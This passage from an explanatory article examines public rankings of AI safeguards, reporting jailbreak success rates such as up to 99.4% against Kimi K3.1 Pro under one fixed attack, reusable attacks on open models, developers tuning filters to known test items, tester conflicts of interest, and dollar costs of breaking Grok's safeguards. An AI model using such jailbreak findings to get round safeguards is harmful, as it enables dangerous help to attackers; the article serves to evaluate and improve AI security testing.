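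Two weeks later, FAR.AI published its own test of the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under one fixed attack. The attack worked in every domain they tested.

A developer could have truthfully reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses 99.7% of harmful requests. The 99.4% figure didn't depend on a clever search or a large query budget, so the 0.3% that the model didn't refuse is almost useless as a guide to what a slightly informed attacker could do. The 99.4% is the highest result, though, not the average.

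These figures aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. An attacker who downloads a model controls the software that runs it, and so can use some attacks that Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers can't. The developer also can't fix copies already downloaded. FAR.AI made this point about DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*, warning that people with little skill could reuse one fixed attack indefinitely.

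Moonshot's attempt to reduce the model's hacking ability is a different kind of protection, since a jailbreak can't give an attacker skills the model lacks. NIST reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, although K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. A ranking of safeguards alone would not show that difference in ability.

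### When developers know the test

Developers can tune their safeguards to a public test. Before publishing the leaderboard, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report so that they could check facts and fix weaknesses. It also suggests that developers could use its method to generate millions of variants and build better safeguards with them. This is good for security, but a developer could train its filters on all 67 building blocks and score a perfect zero without doing much to stop techniques that aren't on the list. Maple and colleagues similarly warn that a test set dominated by well-known attacks gives testers a misleading picture of a model's robustness.

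Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and its contests supply new attacks. Artificial Analysis' index relies partly on public evaluations, which developers can study or train on. However, outsiders can't check whether private requests are harmful or whether the judge grades them properly. As a compromise, FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

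A tester could also measure how much developers have tuned to its test. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it deliberately withheld some attacks. If it also ran those and published both sets of results, readers could see which models resist the known attacks but fail against the others. The withheld building blocks would need to differ in kind from the published ones, since a filter that learned one disguise might also catch a similar one.

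### Testers and the companies they rate

Outside testers often work with the companies they rate. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later ranked first on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A tester might go easy on a partner to keep its access. The partnership could also have helped OpenAI fix the kinds of weakness FAR.AI looks for, which would improve the safeguards but make the test less independent.

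There is some evidence against favoritism. FAR.AI says a benchmark it shared with developers also led Google to make fixes, yet Google's model did badly on the leaderboard. The published thresholds and counts also leave less room for discretion than a general verdict would.

Gray Swan has a more direct conflict of interest because it both sells and ranks safeguards. Its tracker includes results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet." Cygnet is also the name of the commercial defense that people broke in the 2024 study of human attackers. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but someone outside the company needs to confirm any rating of its own product.

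Companies can also influence a ranking by helping decide what it measures. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, worked with Artificial Analysis on the list of risks behind its index, and Gray Swan supported the project. The first version covers the harms that industry partners said concerned them most and leaves out subjects such as manipulation and bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Many of the people who wrote the MLCommons method work for Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia.

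Developers know how their models fail and control access to them, so excluding developers completely would make the tests worse. A better rule would require every ranking to state, next to each model, whether its developer has paid the tester, given it special access or helped to design the test. Readers could then see whether models from developers with such ties do unusually well.

### One score for different conditions

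A single score can also hide differences between models. Suppose an index counts refusing harmful requests twice as heavily as answering harmless ones. One model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 88% and answers 90%. Both score 88.7, but the second complies with six times as many harmful requests. A hospital choosing a chatbot and a government worried about weapons would want different models.

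Artificial Analysis' index raises a similar problem because it compares a company's complete system, including any filters, with an open model on its own. That comparison is fair for measuring what an attacker can get, but it is of little use to a business that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

Even careful testers can publicize figures without the conditions that apply to them. FAR.AI's launch post says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report says testers found no universal biology jailbreak on that model. The post also puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens first. The $24 figure is probably a simple average for that domain, but someone who reads only the post wouldn't know that a second method gives a figure more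 than eight times as high.

The Frontier Model Forum's framework, which Ferreira reported in November, grades jailbreaks on several criteria, and rankings could do the same for safeguards. FAR.AI has already published enough to write a fuller entry for Fable 5. The entry would be dated July 2026 and report that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 static variants, tested only chat, used no adaptive attacks, and relied on a judge that missed about a quarter of successful attacks on other models.
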